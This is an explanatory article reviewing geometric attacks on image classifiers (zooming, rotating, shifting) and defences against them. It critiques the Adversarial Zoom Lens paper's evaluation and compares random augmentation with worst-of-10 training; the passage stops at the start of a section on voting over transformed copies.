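# Defences against zoom-in and geometric attacks on vision models

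## How zooming, rotating or moving a camera can make a model fail

A geometric attack makes a vision model give a wrong answer by changing where things appear in the image. The attacker zooms in, rotates or shifts the image, or moves the camera, without changing the object. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a classifier labels a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker. Researchers have proposed many defences, but much of the difficulty is in telling whether one works, because a model can do well on randomly transformed images and still fail when an attacker searches for transformations that fool it.

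An image classifier is a function from numbers to a label. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), so the input is 150,528 numbers. The model uses layers of arithmetic, with coefficients learned from labelled photos, to compute a score for each label on a fixed list, and it outputs the label with the highest score. For ImageNet, the photo collection behind many of the experiments in this field, the list has 1,000 labels. Turning a picture by ten degrees changes the input numbers, and nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that the label will stay the same. Any tolerance the model has for such changes comes mostly from its training photos, and people tend to take photos with the camera level and the subject near the middle.

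The input size is also fixed. *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu and Shi, 2022) lists it as 224 by 224 pixels for VGG16, ResNet and GoogleNet, three widely used networks. Software has to bring every photo, zoomed or not, to that size before the classifier runs.

### Computing the transformed image

The computation needs a rule for positions and then a rule for pixel values. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate the image by an angle $\theta$ around its centre and then shift it by $\delta u$ pixels one way and $\delta v$ the other. A rotation matrix $R$ turns each pixel position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, and the shift is then added to give the new position $(u', v')$:

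$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = R \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a 30-degree rotation and no shift, a point 100 pixels to the side of the centre moves to (86.6, 50), about 52 pixels from where it began.

The new positions rarely fall on whole pixels, and pushing every old pixel forward would leave gaps. So for each pixel of the new image, the software computes where its content came from in the old image and reads off a value there. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a traffic sign and a camera that turns sideways. Pixel (34, 47) of the new image traces back to position (34.4, 53.5) in the old one. No pixel sits at that position,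 so bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it, in which nearer pixels count for more. The two pixels with first coordinate 34 get a weight of 30% each, and the two with first coordinate 35 get 20% each.

Some pixels in the transformed image correspond to points outside the original image, where there are no pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues make these pixels black, so a rotated photo has black corners. Some of the original content is also cut off at the edges.

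Zooming in on an existing file is simpler still. Hu and Shi crop $N$ pixels from the width and the same number from the height, then enlarge what remains to the original size with bilinear interpolation. For an image of width $W$ the magnification is

$$m = \frac{W}{W-N}.$$

Their values of $N$ run from 6 to 60 in steps of 6. On an image 224 pixels wide, these would be mild zooms, with a magnification $m$ between 1.03 and 1.37. If the crop is centred, every point moves straight outwards, from $(u, v)$ to $(mu, mv)$. Zooming out can't be simulated by cropping, because the image doesn't include what lay beyond its border. Hu and Shi (2022), who used zooming as an attack in *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, had to photograph the scene at a shorter focal length to test zooming out.

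### Zooming in compared with moving closer

Zooming in and moving the camera closer both make an object bigger in the image. The two are equivalent for a flat poster that faces the camera and fills the frame, but not for a street. Hu and Shi's description of enlarging an image as equivalent to taking it from a shorter distance therefore doesn't always hold.

In the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies $X$ to the side and $Z$ ahead appears at a distance $fX/Z$ from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens. Optical zoom changes $f$, which multiplies every position by the same factor. A step forward of $d$ changes $Z$ to $Z-d$, which multiplies each position by $Z/(Z-d)$, a factor that is larger for near objects than for far ones. If a road sign is 10 metres from the camera and a tree behind it is 40 metres from the camera, a zoom of 1.25 enlarges both by 1.25,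 but walking 2 metres forward enlarges the sign by 1.25 and the tree by only 1.05.

*When Left Is Right?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for continuous motion. Under zoom, every point moves outwards at a rate set by the focal length alone. Under forward motion, the rate is the camera's speed divided by the point's depth, so the two patterns match only if everything in view is at the same depth. The difference in movement between near and far points is called parallax. Zooming produces no parallax, and *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2025) points out that turning the camera on the spot doesn't either.

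Zooming in and walking forward also crop the picture differently. The 1.25 zoom keeps the middle 80% of the width at every depth. After the 2-metre walk, the frame covers 95% of the former width at the distance of the tree and 80% at the distance of the sign. The sign has also grown relative to the background, so it hides more of what stands behind it, whereas zooming never changes which parts of the scene are hidden behind others. Zooming out adds surroundings at the border. Stepping back does that and also uncovers some of the background. Turning the camera adds a strip on one side and removes one from the other.

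Cropping and enlarging existing images is an easy way to make thousands of training images for a defence. The results imitate a lens zooming in, though without the extra detail a real lens would capture, but they do not show how a scene with depth changes as a camera approaches it. Flat objects are an exception because a single formula, the homography, maps one view of a flat surface onto another.

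### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Suppose somebody tests a classifier on ten photos at five zoom levels and finds that it gets nine out of ten right at every level. These five levels are the attack range, meaning the set of transformations that the attacker may use. Average-case accuracy is accuracy at one fixed transformation, or on transformations drawn at random from the attack range, and here it is 90% whichever way one computes it. The errors might fall like this:

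| Photo | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Right at every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right | right | no |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 6 to 10 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |

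Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every transformation the attacker tries. Here it is 50%. If all five errors had been on photo 1, the average and worst-case accuracy would both be 90%. So when average accuracy over five levels is 90%, worst-case accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With ten levels, the same average would allow ten errors, one on each photo, so worst-case accuracy could be 0%.

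Papers on attacks often report the attack success rate instead. This is the share of the images the model first classified correctly for which the attacker finds a transformation that causes an error. If the classifier in the example gets all ten photos right before any zooming, the rate is 50%. Worst-case accuracy and the success rate don't always add up to 100%, because an image the model got wrong from the start lowers worst-case accuracy but is left out of the success rate.

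The gap is just as wide on real photos. Engstrom and colleagues took a standard ImageNet classifier and allowed rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 24 pixels, about a tenth of the image size. Accuracy was 75.96% on the untouched photos and 63.39% on randomly transformed ones. When they searched for a transformation that would fool the classifier on each photo, accuracy fell to 31.42%, an attack success rate of about 59%.

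The black corners and lost edge content that come with rotating or shifting a photo do not explain these errors. Engstrom and colleagues placed each photo on a larger black canvas, so that no rotation or shift pushed any of it out of the frame, and trained a model on these images. Its worst-case accuracy was 15.38%, lower than without the larger canvas.

Rotation still makes newer networks less accurate. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of every design it tests falls steadily as the rotation increases from 0 to 20 degrees, even without a search for the worst angle.

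Measured worst-case accuracy depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for transformations that fool the model. Grid search tries every transformation on a regular grid over the attack range. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and 5 shifts in each of two directions, or 775 versions of every photo. Worst-of-k takes less computation. It tries k random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. In the ten-photo example, each of the first five photos has one bad level out of five, so k random tries all miss it with probability $(4/5)^k$. If wrong answers always carry the higher loss, the tester will on average measure an accuracy of 90% with one try, 76% with three and 55% with ten for the same classifier.

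On the ImageNet model, accuracy was 47.83% under the worst-of-10 attack and 31.42% under grid search. A third attack, which follows the gradient, was much weaker. It repeatedly computes which small change of angle or shift would raise the loss fastest and takes a step in that direction. After 200 steps, accuracy was still 63.12%, about the same as under random transformations. Testing with this attack alone would have made the model seem twice as robust as it was under grid search.

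The reason seems to be that the errors are scattered. In Hu and Shi's zoom experiments, a photo of a snail was classified as an isopod (a relative of the woodlouse) at $N = 30$, a snail at 36, an isopod again at 42, a snail at 48 and a leaf beetle at 54. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks, where a method that only moves uphill gets stuck. Even a grid search can miss an error between two of its points, so the worst-case accuracy found by any search is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

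### Pixel perturbations and image-scaling attacks

Most research on attacks against vision models has studied pixel perturbations, which are small, bounded changes to pixel values that leave the content where it is. A geometric transformation that is barely visible can change pixel values far more. For example, when a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts by a single pixel, every pixel in the image flips from one extreme to the other. As Durand and colleagues explain, a bound large enough to include all the rotated and shifted versions of a photo would also include many images that no rotation or shift could produce, and a guarantee for all of those is too much to expect from a network.

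A geometric attacker also has far fewer parameters to vary. Rotation and shift together have three and zoom has one, while a small colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Trying every combination on a grid is therefore practical for geometric changes but infeasible for pixel changes.

Training a network to resist pixel perturbations gives it little or no protection against rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that on handwritten digits, a network trained this way had a worst-case accuracy of 1.20% under these changes, compared with 26.02% for an ordinary network. On small colour photos, worst-case accuracy was only slightly higher with this training, at 6% compared with 3%.

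In an image-scaling attack, the attacker edits chosen pixels of a large image so that a second, hidden picture appears when software shrinks it. This is a separate problem from camera zoom. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), for example, a sloth becomes a shark when the image is shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the attack exploits shrinking algorithms that do not use all pixels equally. It works whatever the classifier, so the fix belongs in the shrinking software.

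### Who controls the geometry

Often no attacker chooses the change in view. Objects sit off-centre, cameras hang slightly crooked, and a road sign grows in the frame as a car drives towards it. The average-case figure seems right for such natural variation if the random draws resemble what the camera will meet, but a camera on an approaching car captures the same sign at many sizes. If signs behaved like the ten photos above, half of them would be mislabelled at some point during the approach.

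A person who positions the object has a little more control. He can hang a sign at a tilt or lay a parcel at an odd angle under a scanner, and he may have tested poses on a copy of the model beforehand. On site he gets few attempts and can only use poses the object can physically take.

Someone with access to the camera can change the zoom, twist the mount or put something over the lens. This affects everything in view until someone notices. An attacker who can edit the image file has the most freedom. She can set the rotation angle to within a fraction of a degree and, if the service returns an answer each time, submit hundreds of versions. She could also alter the pixels directly, so she would choose a geometric attack mainly because it takes no skill and a slightly rotated photo does not look suspicious.

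Attackers differ in what they can manipulate and in how much they know about the model. Following the gradient requires full knowledge of the model's inner workings. Grid search and worst-of-k need only its outputs, so keeping the model secret does little to stop them if the attacker can submit images.

When judging a defence, the most important thing an attacker can know is how the defender has changed the system. An adaptive attacker knows this and designs the attack against the defended model. Suppose the defender of the ten-photo classifier retrains it until it classifies every photo correctly at all five zoom levels. An attacker who tries only those five levels again will find no errors, so the defence will appear perfect. An adaptive attacker instead searches the retrained model for new errors, starting with the zoom levels in between.

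## The zoom-in attack and training on zoomed images

In 2022, Hu and Shi proposed Adversarial Zoom Lens, an attack that uses only zoom, and a defence that trains the network on zoomed images (paper revised May 2023). The defence is simple and may well help a little, but there is no good evidence that it stops the attack. The training images cover less than a third of the zoom range that the attacker may search, and none are zoomed out, even though zooming out caused most of the errors in the paper's own camera tests.

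### How the attack picks a zoom level

The attacker has one parameter to choose, the magnification $m$. He starts with an object whose correct label is $Y$ and a set $M$ of magnifications, which in the revised paper runs from 0.5 (everything appears half as large) to 5.4. For each $m$ he produces a zoomed image $X_m$, runs the classifier on it and notes $p_Y(X_m)$, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. He then keeps the image for which this probability is lowest:

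$$m^* = \arg\min_{m \in M} \; p_Y(X_m).$$

If the classifier's top label for $X_{m^*}$ is something other than $Y$, the attack has succeeded.

Classifiers usually train with the loss $-\log p_Y$, so the image with the lowest confidence in the correct label also has the highest loss. Adversarial Zoom Lens is therefore a grid search over a single parameter. It needs the classifier's outputs but not its inner workings, and it takes little computation. Covering the zoom range from 0.5 to 5.4 in steps of 0.1 takes 50 images, compared with the 775 that Engstrom and colleagues used for rotations and shifts.

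On digital images, the attack success rate was 33.7% against ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, and 51.0% against AlexNet, a 2012 network with far fewer layers.

A slightly better search might have found more errors. *Zoom In/out Hostile Attack!*, a summary on the website AI-SCHOLAR, describes the search as checking only the image with the lowest confidence. Suppose that at a magnification of 0.7 the classifier gives the correct label 30% confidence and no other label more than 20%, while at 1.5 it gives the correct label 40% and a wrong one 45%. The search keeps the image at 0.7, which is classified correctly, and reports a failure, even though the classifier mislabels the image at 1.5. The attacker already has the outputs for every zoom level, so checking them all would require no further queries. If Hu and Shi followed the procedure as described, their success rates are lower limits,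 even for the zoom levels they tried.

### The phone-camera tests

In the attack scenario AI-SCHOLAR describes, a self-driving car's automatic zoom lens changes magnification as the car passes a road sign. For the physical tests, Hu and Shi used the zoom on a phone camera, which can zoom out as well as in. The revised paper has results for nine positions, at distances of 6, 9 and 12 metres.

The classifier was wrong at all nine positions at magnifications from 0.5 to 0.8, at six of them at 1.0 (no zoom), and at none of them at 2.0.

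The classifier had failed at those six positions before the zoom changed, so they provide little evidence about the attack. Zooming out caused an error at each of the other three, but three positions are a small sample.

The size of the object in the image explains the pattern fairly well. At magnification $m$, an object at distance $d$ appears as large as it would at distance $d/m$ without zoom. At a magnification of 2.0, the nine positions are equivalent to distances of 3 to 6 metres, and the classifier was always right. Without zoom, the distances are 6 to 12 metres, and it was right a third of the time. Magnifications of 0.5 to 0.8 are equivalent to distances of 7.5 to 24 metres, and it was always wrong. So the physical attack seems to work mainly by making an object that already looks small in the image look even smaller.

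Zooming in can cause errors with a real camera too. AI-SCHOLAR describes an example from the paper's first version, where the classifier mistook a road sign for a signal when the phone enlarged it 1.3 times. But the revised results give a defender much more reason to worry about zooming out.

### Accuracy at fixed zoom levels

In their other 2022 paper, Hu and Shi measured how accuracy falls at fixed zoom levels, without any search. They took 50 photos from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and made ten enlarged copies of each photo, cropping $N$ pixels with $N$ running from 6 to 60. They call the resulting 500,000 images ImageNet-CS. Accuracy fell steadily with zoom for all six networks they compared:

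| Network | No zoom | N = 30 | N = 60 | Loss from no zoom to N = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85.83% | 81.61% | 74.97% | 10.86 points |
| VGG19 | 82.51% | 77.55% | 69.46% | 13.05 points |
| DenseNet | 82.14% | 78.54% | 72.31% | 9.83 points |
| MobileNet | 80.70% | 76.71% | 69.75% | 10.95 points |
| GoogleNet | 75.87% | 72.69% | 66.33% | 9.54 points |
| AlexNet | 71.59% | 67.09% | 58.62% | 12.97 points |

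Hu and Shi's original results list 88.33% accuracy for ResNet at $N = 18$, which would mean that a slight zoom improves accuracy. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a second table in the same paper lists 83.33% for ResNet50 at that level and matches the first table at every other level.

Making the network deeper raised its accuracy but barely reduced how much accuracy it lost to zooming. An 18-layer ResNet fell from 77.90% on unzoomed photos to 66.90% at the largest zoom, a drop of 11 points, while a 152-layer one fell from 88.92% to 79.00%, a drop of about 10.

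Hu and Shi's accuracies are suspiciously high, about 10 points above those in two other papers for ResNet-50 and 15 points above the one available for AlexNet. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a study of how zoom affects classification, reports 75.75% for ResNet-50 and 56.16% for AlexNet. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022) reports 76.13% for ResNet-50. Both papers used ImageNet's validation photos, which are kept apart from the training photos.

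Hu and Shi write that they used the validation set and picked 50 photos at random from each category. But the validation set contains exactly 50 photos per category, so they would not have needed to select any. The most likely explanation is that they drew their photos from the training set, which the networks had already learned from. Better-trained versions of the networks could account for some of the difference, but are unlikely to account for 15 points on AlexNet.

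The losses at a fixed zoom are much smaller than the success rates of the search. ResNet50's loss of 10.86 points at $N = 60$ is about 13% of the photos it first got right, compared with a success rate of 33.7% for the search. For AlexNet the figures are 18% and 51.0%. Such a gap is expected between average-case and worst-case testing, but the comparison is rough because the test images differ and the zoom levels may too. The fixed-zoom loss is also a net figure, since zooming may correct some of the network's initial errors.

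If an attacker could choose among the eleven levels in ImageNet-CS (no zoom and the ten values of $N$) for each photo, ResNet50's worst-case accuracy would be at most 74.97%, its accuracy at the hardest level. It would be lower if ResNet50 misclassified other photos at easier levels, but Hu and Shi do not report the per-photo results needed to calculate the difference.

### Three training recipes that were not made for zoom

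Hu and Shi also tested whether general improvements in training protect ResNet50 against zooming. They tried three existing recipes:

- AugMix trains on mixtures of altered copies of each photo, made with rotations, shifts and changes of colour, among other things. An extra term in the loss pushes the network towards giving the same output for different copies of one photo.
- ResNet-RS keeps the basic ResNet design but uses a better training procedure and better rules for enlarging the network.
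- NF-ResNet50 leaves out normalisation, a step in which most networks rescale the values inside a layer during training. To keep training stable, it limits the size of each update instead.

All three did better than the ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet-CS. Hu and Shi show the comparisons only in charts and conclude that the recipes make the network more robust to zooming.

The charts do not show whether AugMix and ResNet-RS make a network more robust to zooming. A recipe that made a network three points more accurate on every kind of photo would score above the ordinary ResNet50 at every zoom level without making zooming any less harmful. The deeper ResNets, for example, had nearly all of their advantage before any zoom. Evidence of robustness would be a smaller loss of accuracy between $N = 0$ and $N = 60$, and Hu and Shi give no numbers for that. They also note that accuracy with AugMix and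 ResNet-RS still falls as the magnification rises.

They write in their conclusion that two other training methods, adversarial prop and noisy student training, add some robustness, but the paper contains no experiments on either.

### Training on zoomed copies

To defend specifically against zoom, Hu and Shi built a dataset called ImageNet-ZI (for "zoom in") in the same way as ImageNet-CS. It has 50,000 ImageNet photos with ten enlarged copies of each, again with $N$ from 6 to 60. They trained a ResNet50 on these images and called it Defense-ResNet50.

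Hu and Shi describe training on ImageNet-ZI as adversarial training. The term usually means training on inputs that fool the current version of the model. In the worst-of-10 training of Engstrom and colleagues, for example, the network learns from the worst of ten random transformations. ImageNet-ZI instead contains the same ten zoom levels for every photo, whether or not they cause errors, so training on it is similar to random augmentation, but with fixed zooms.

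The size of the gain is hard to establish. The revised paper shows it only in a chart, and Hu and Shi write that robustness improved "to some extent". AI-SCHOLAR's summary of the first version calls the improvement great, citing a chart in which accuracy is higher with the extra training at every zoom factor, but it gives no numbers either.

A network that is more accurate at every zoom level would still make fewer mistakes under natural variation, such as when a car's camera records signs at different sizes within the trained range. An attacker who searches for a bad zoom level is a much harder test, and assessing it starts with comparing the range he can search with the range covered in training.

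#### How much of the attack range the training covers

If Hu and Shi's description of ImageNet-CS is taken literally, they cropped $N$ pixels in total from the width, so the largest magnification is 1.37 for an image 224 pixels wide. The losses they report seem too large for such a mild zoom. If they instead cropped $N$ pixels from each side, the largest magnification is $224/(224-120) = 2.15$.

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* independently tested ResNet-50's accuracy at known magnifications, so its results can be used to check each reading. The table compares Hu and Shi's accuracy losses, in percentage points, with the loss this test found at the nearest magnification under each reading.

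| N | Loss on ImageNet-CS | Magnification if N is the total | Independent loss near that zoom | Magnification if N is per side | Independent loss near that zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.3 | 1.12 | 0.8 | 1.27 | 2.4 |
| 42 | 6.3 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 6.1 |
| 48 | 7.7 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 1.75 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 10.9 | 1.37 | 3.5 | 2.15 | not tested |

Cropping from each side fits much better and agrees with AI-SCHOLAR's description of ImageNet-ZI, in which Hu and Shi remove a frame $N$ pixels wide from around the image. So the largest zoom in the training images was probably about 2.15, though this too is an inference and assumes that they cropped the photos after reducing them to 224 pixels.

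Even on this more generous reading, the attack range is far wider than the training range. An object's size in the image doubles 3.4 times between magnifications of 0.5 and 5.4. Training from 1.0 to 2.15 covers 1.1 of those doublings, and training up to 1.37 would cover less than half of one. An adaptive attacker who knew how Hu and Shi had built ImageNet-ZI would start outside the training range, at 0.5 or 3.

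An attacker would have had no difficulty in the phone-camera tests. The classifier failed at every position for zooms between 0.5 and 0.8, where Defense-ResNet50 has no training images, and succeeded at every position at 2.0, which the training probably covers. So the defence concentrates on zooms that helped the classifier in these tests. The network may have learned something about size that also helps with smaller objects, but Hu and Shi report no result that shows this.

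The extra images may also have taught the network less than one would expect from their number, because standard ImageNet training already crops a random part of each photo and enlarges it to the input size. Taesiri and colleagues describe this step, RandomResizedCrop, as basically a random zoom-in. Even without the extra images, objects therefore tend to look larger in training than in testing. Adding more enlarged copies widens this gap and could conceivably make the network worse on small objects.

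#### Whether the test was fair

Hu and Shi do not state that they tested Defense-ResNet50 on photos it had not trained on. If the training and test photos were the same, the higher accuracy at every zoom level could come largely from memorising those photos. A network trained on ten enlarged copies of one snail photo may learn to recognise that photo, with its leaf and background, without getting better at recognising zoomed snails.

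All the copies of a photo have to go in the same set, either training or test. Suppose a tester instead put the copies with $N = 6, 18, 30, 42$ and 54 in the training set and the others in the test set. Every test image would then be nearly identical to a training image, differing by only six pixels of cropping, and the network would seem to cope with zoom levels it had never trained on.

Hu and Shi also do not appear to have run their search again on the defended network, so it is unclear how training changed the 33.7% success rate that the search had against the undefended ResNet50. Accuracy at ten fixed levels can rise while the worst level for each photo stays as bad as before, or while the errors move to levels between the ten. Measuring the new success rate would require at least new photos, the whole range from 0.5 to 5.4 and a fresh search on Defense-ResNet50 for every photo. At 50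 images per photo, a test on 1,000 photos would take 50,000 runs of the classifier, the same number as one pass over ImageNet's validation set.

### Zooming out

Results on ordinary photos also suggest that zooming out deserves more attention. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* covers both directions on the ImageNet validation photos, using two ResNets and two vision transformers, a newer design that divides the image into patches and compares them with each other. The table gives the results for both ResNets and the smaller transformer:

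| Magnification | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 64.5% | 58.8% |
| 0.8 | 74.2% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| 1.0 | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| 1.4 | 72.7% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| 1.75 | 68.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

Halving the image size lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 16.6 points, twice as much as enlarging the image 1.75 times. The transformer lost less than ResNet-50 when images were enlarged 1.75 times (5.3 points), but slightly more when they were halved. These are average-case figures, with one zoom level applied to all photos, so searching for the worst zoom level for each photo would find more errors.

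A defender who wants to train on zoomed-out images has to decide what goes around the shrunken photo. Taesiri and colleagues filled the border with black in their experiments on zooming out. A real lens would show more of the scene there, so a network trained on black borders might learn to handle them and still fail on real scenes. The defender could instead treat the middle of a large photo as the normal view and the whole photo as the zoomed-out one, which gives real surroundings. Photographing objects at several zoom settings would be better still, but doing so for 1,000 categories is a lot of work.

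Training cannot recover information that the image no longer contains. Shrinking a photo to half its width inside a 224-pixel frame leaves a quarter of its pixels, and shrinking it to a fifth leaves 4%. At the other end of the attack range, magnifying the photo 5.4 times keeps about 3% of its original area. If the object filled the original frame, the magnified image may show only a patch of fur that nobody could identify. But the same zoom makes a road sign 12 metres away look as large as it would at 2.2 metres, which should make it easier to recognise.

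Worst-case accuracy measured over zoom factors from 0.5 to 5.4 includes two kinds of error. A defence might fix errors on images where the object is still recognisable, but even a perfect classifier would fail on images that no longer show enough to identify it. A fair test of a zoom defence would need people to check which zoomed images they can still recognise, or a zoom range that depends on the object's size.

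### Using zoom as a remedy

An image classifier can usually label a photo correctly at some zoom level. Taesiri and colleagues made 324 versions of each ImageNet photo, using 36 crop sizes and 9 crop positions, and counted a photo as correct if the classifier got at least one version right. By this measure, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.75% to 96.78%, and even AlexNet's rose from 56.16% to 90.03%.

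Some of that comes from having 324 tries, since that many random guesses among 1,000 labels would include the right one for about a third of the photos. But with only the 36 most useful versions, where guessing would be right for 3.6% of the photos, ResNet-50 still reached 94.46%.

Choosing the best zoom for each photo reverses the attacker's search for the worst one, but it requires knowing the correct label, which a defender does not have. Taesiri and colleagues found that combining a network's predictions over several zoomed-in versions of an image raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos but lowered it on sketches and other artistic renderings. Always zooming out also lowered accuracy on these artistic images. None of these tests involved an attacker.

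Zooming back in can undo a zoom-out attack only if the image still contains the detail. A phone photo is thousands of pixels wide before software shrinks it to 224 pixels for the classifier. If the attacker zooms out to 0.5, the system can crop the middle of the full-size photo and recover a sharp view of the sign. If only the 224-pixel version remains, enlarging it does not restore the lost detail.

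Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and online services often shrink a large image before the model processes it. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven of these models from four vendors with printed codes and 601 questions about small objects in real photos. On a small image, the smallest text the models could read half the time was 6 pixels high or less. For a photo of 7680 by 4320 pixels at default settings, the predicted limit rose to between 10 and 13 pixels. Zooming into the original recovered much of the lost detail.

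Zooming into every part of every image takes a lot of computation, so Vohra and Xu looked for rules that require less. With Claude, Anthropic's model, cutting the image into enlarged tiles only when the first reply was unsure scored within 1.4 points of always using tiles. An attacker could get around such a rule by searching for a zoom level at which the model is confident but wrong, so that it never receives the tiles. Vohra and Xu studied ordinary use and did not test this attack.

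Zooming in can help a model by recovering lost detail, removing the surroundings, or making the model process the region a second time. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) separates these effects by taking questions that a model gets right only after zooming and changing one part of the second look at a time. If zooming out causes errors because pixels are missing, a defence needs the full-size photo, but if the extra surroundings distract the model, training on zoomed-out scenes might be enough.

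Both of these papers treat zoom as helpful to the model. There appears to be no published defence from 2025 or 2026 against zoom attacks, and no replication of Adversarial Zoom Lens, though work under another name would be easy to miss. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Hu and Shi's paper only as a preprint.

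## Training on random and on worst-case transformations

Researchers have tested training against rotations and shifts more thoroughly than training against zoom. Engstrom and colleagues compared several training methods, testing each by searching 775 transformations of every test photo for an error. On ImageNet, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy from 31.42% to only 32.90%. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised it to 52.76%, and adding a vote over several transformed copies of each photo raised it to 56%. An attacker who searches can still find an error on about a quarter of the photos that the best network first classified correctly.

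### Average loss and maximum loss

Let $T(x;t)$ be the image $x$ after transformation $t$, $S$ the attack range, $f_w$ a network with coefficients $w$, and $L$ the loss. Random augmentation looks for the coefficients that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim S} \; L\big(f_w(T(x;t)),\, y\big).$$

The first $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training images $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and the second is an average over transformations drawn at random from $S$. Worst-case training puts a maximum in place of the second average:

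$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{t \in S} \; L\big(f_w(T(x;t)),\, y\big).$$

Minimising the average loss over transformations takes little extra computation. One random transformation per image is enough at each training step, because high and low draws cancel out over many steps. Minimising the maximum loss takes more computation, because a single random draw usually falls well below the maximum. The trainer has to search for the worst transformation of every image, then search again the next time the image comes up, because the network has changed in the meantime.

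A normal training step runs the network once forwards to compute the loss and once backwards to work out how to change each coefficient. A grid search over 775 transformations would require 775 forward passes and one backward pass, 388 times as many in total. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used a rough approximation called worst-of-10 training, which trains on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. This takes eleven passes instead of two, which fits their estimate that training takes roughly six times as long. With one draw instead of ten, the method is the same as random augmentation.

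Training on the worst of ten random draws helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose 10% of the attack range fools the network on a certain photo. Random augmentation trains on a fooling version of that photo 10% of the time, and worst-of-10 training does so 65% of the time. If only 1% of the range fools the network, the figures drop to 1% and 10%. But that 1% would contain about eight of the 775 grid points, so an attacker who tries every grid point would very probably find one that works.

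### Results on three datasets

Engstrom and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in ten categories, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet. The attacks again rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some networks were trained on this range and others on a wider one, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13%. The attacks did not include zoom, so the results do not show whether these methods would stop an attacker who zooms.

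The table gives clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on untransformed images, and worst-case accuracy under the grid search.

| Training | MNIST, worst case | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Random augmentation | 95.79% | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Random augmentation, wider range | 96.95% | 88.83% | 61.69% | 66.19% | 33.86% |
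| Worst-of-10 | 97.32% | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.88% | 91.00% | 71.15% | 74.64% | 50.23% |

On digits, random augmentation alone nearly solves the problem. On CIFAR-10 it helps a great deal, and worst-of-10 training adds another ten points. On ImageNet, only worst-of-10 training makes much difference. Training on a wider range of transformations than the attacker may use helped slightly in every case except worst-of-10 training on ImageNet, where it lowered worst-case accuracy by 2.5 points.

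On ImageNet, nearly all of the gain from worst-of-10 training is against rotation. Worst-case accuracy rose from 44.98% to 61.06% when the attacker could only rotate the image, but only from 60.42% to 61.18% when the attacker could only shift it. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, so the network had already trained on many off-centre objects.

The gap between average and worst-case accuracy also remained large. The network with worst-of-10 training correctly classified 73.19% of randomly transformed ImageNet photos, about 20 points above its worst-case accuracy.

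#### Why random augmentation did so badly on ImageNet

Random augmentation lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by ten points, while worst-of-10 training did not lower it. This is odd because worst-of-10 training uses harder images from the same range of transformations, so it should lower accuracy more.

When the attacker could only shift the image, the randomly augmented network had a worst-case accuracy of 45.72%, far below the standard network's 60.42%, probably because standard training includes random cropping. Engstrom and colleagues also trained a network without cropping, and its accuracy under the same attack was 45.17%. The random rotations and shifts may therefore have replaced the usual crops instead of adding to them. If so, the fair baseline is the network without crops, whose worst-case accuracy under the full attack was 16.52%, and random augmentation doubled that.

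This is an inference, as Engstrom and colleagues offer no explanation, but it means the 20-point lead of worst-of-10 training over random augmentation on ImageNet may partly reflect some other difference in training. The 10-point lead on CIFAR-10 is easier to trust because clean accuracy there was nearly the same with both methods.

### Voting over transformed copies

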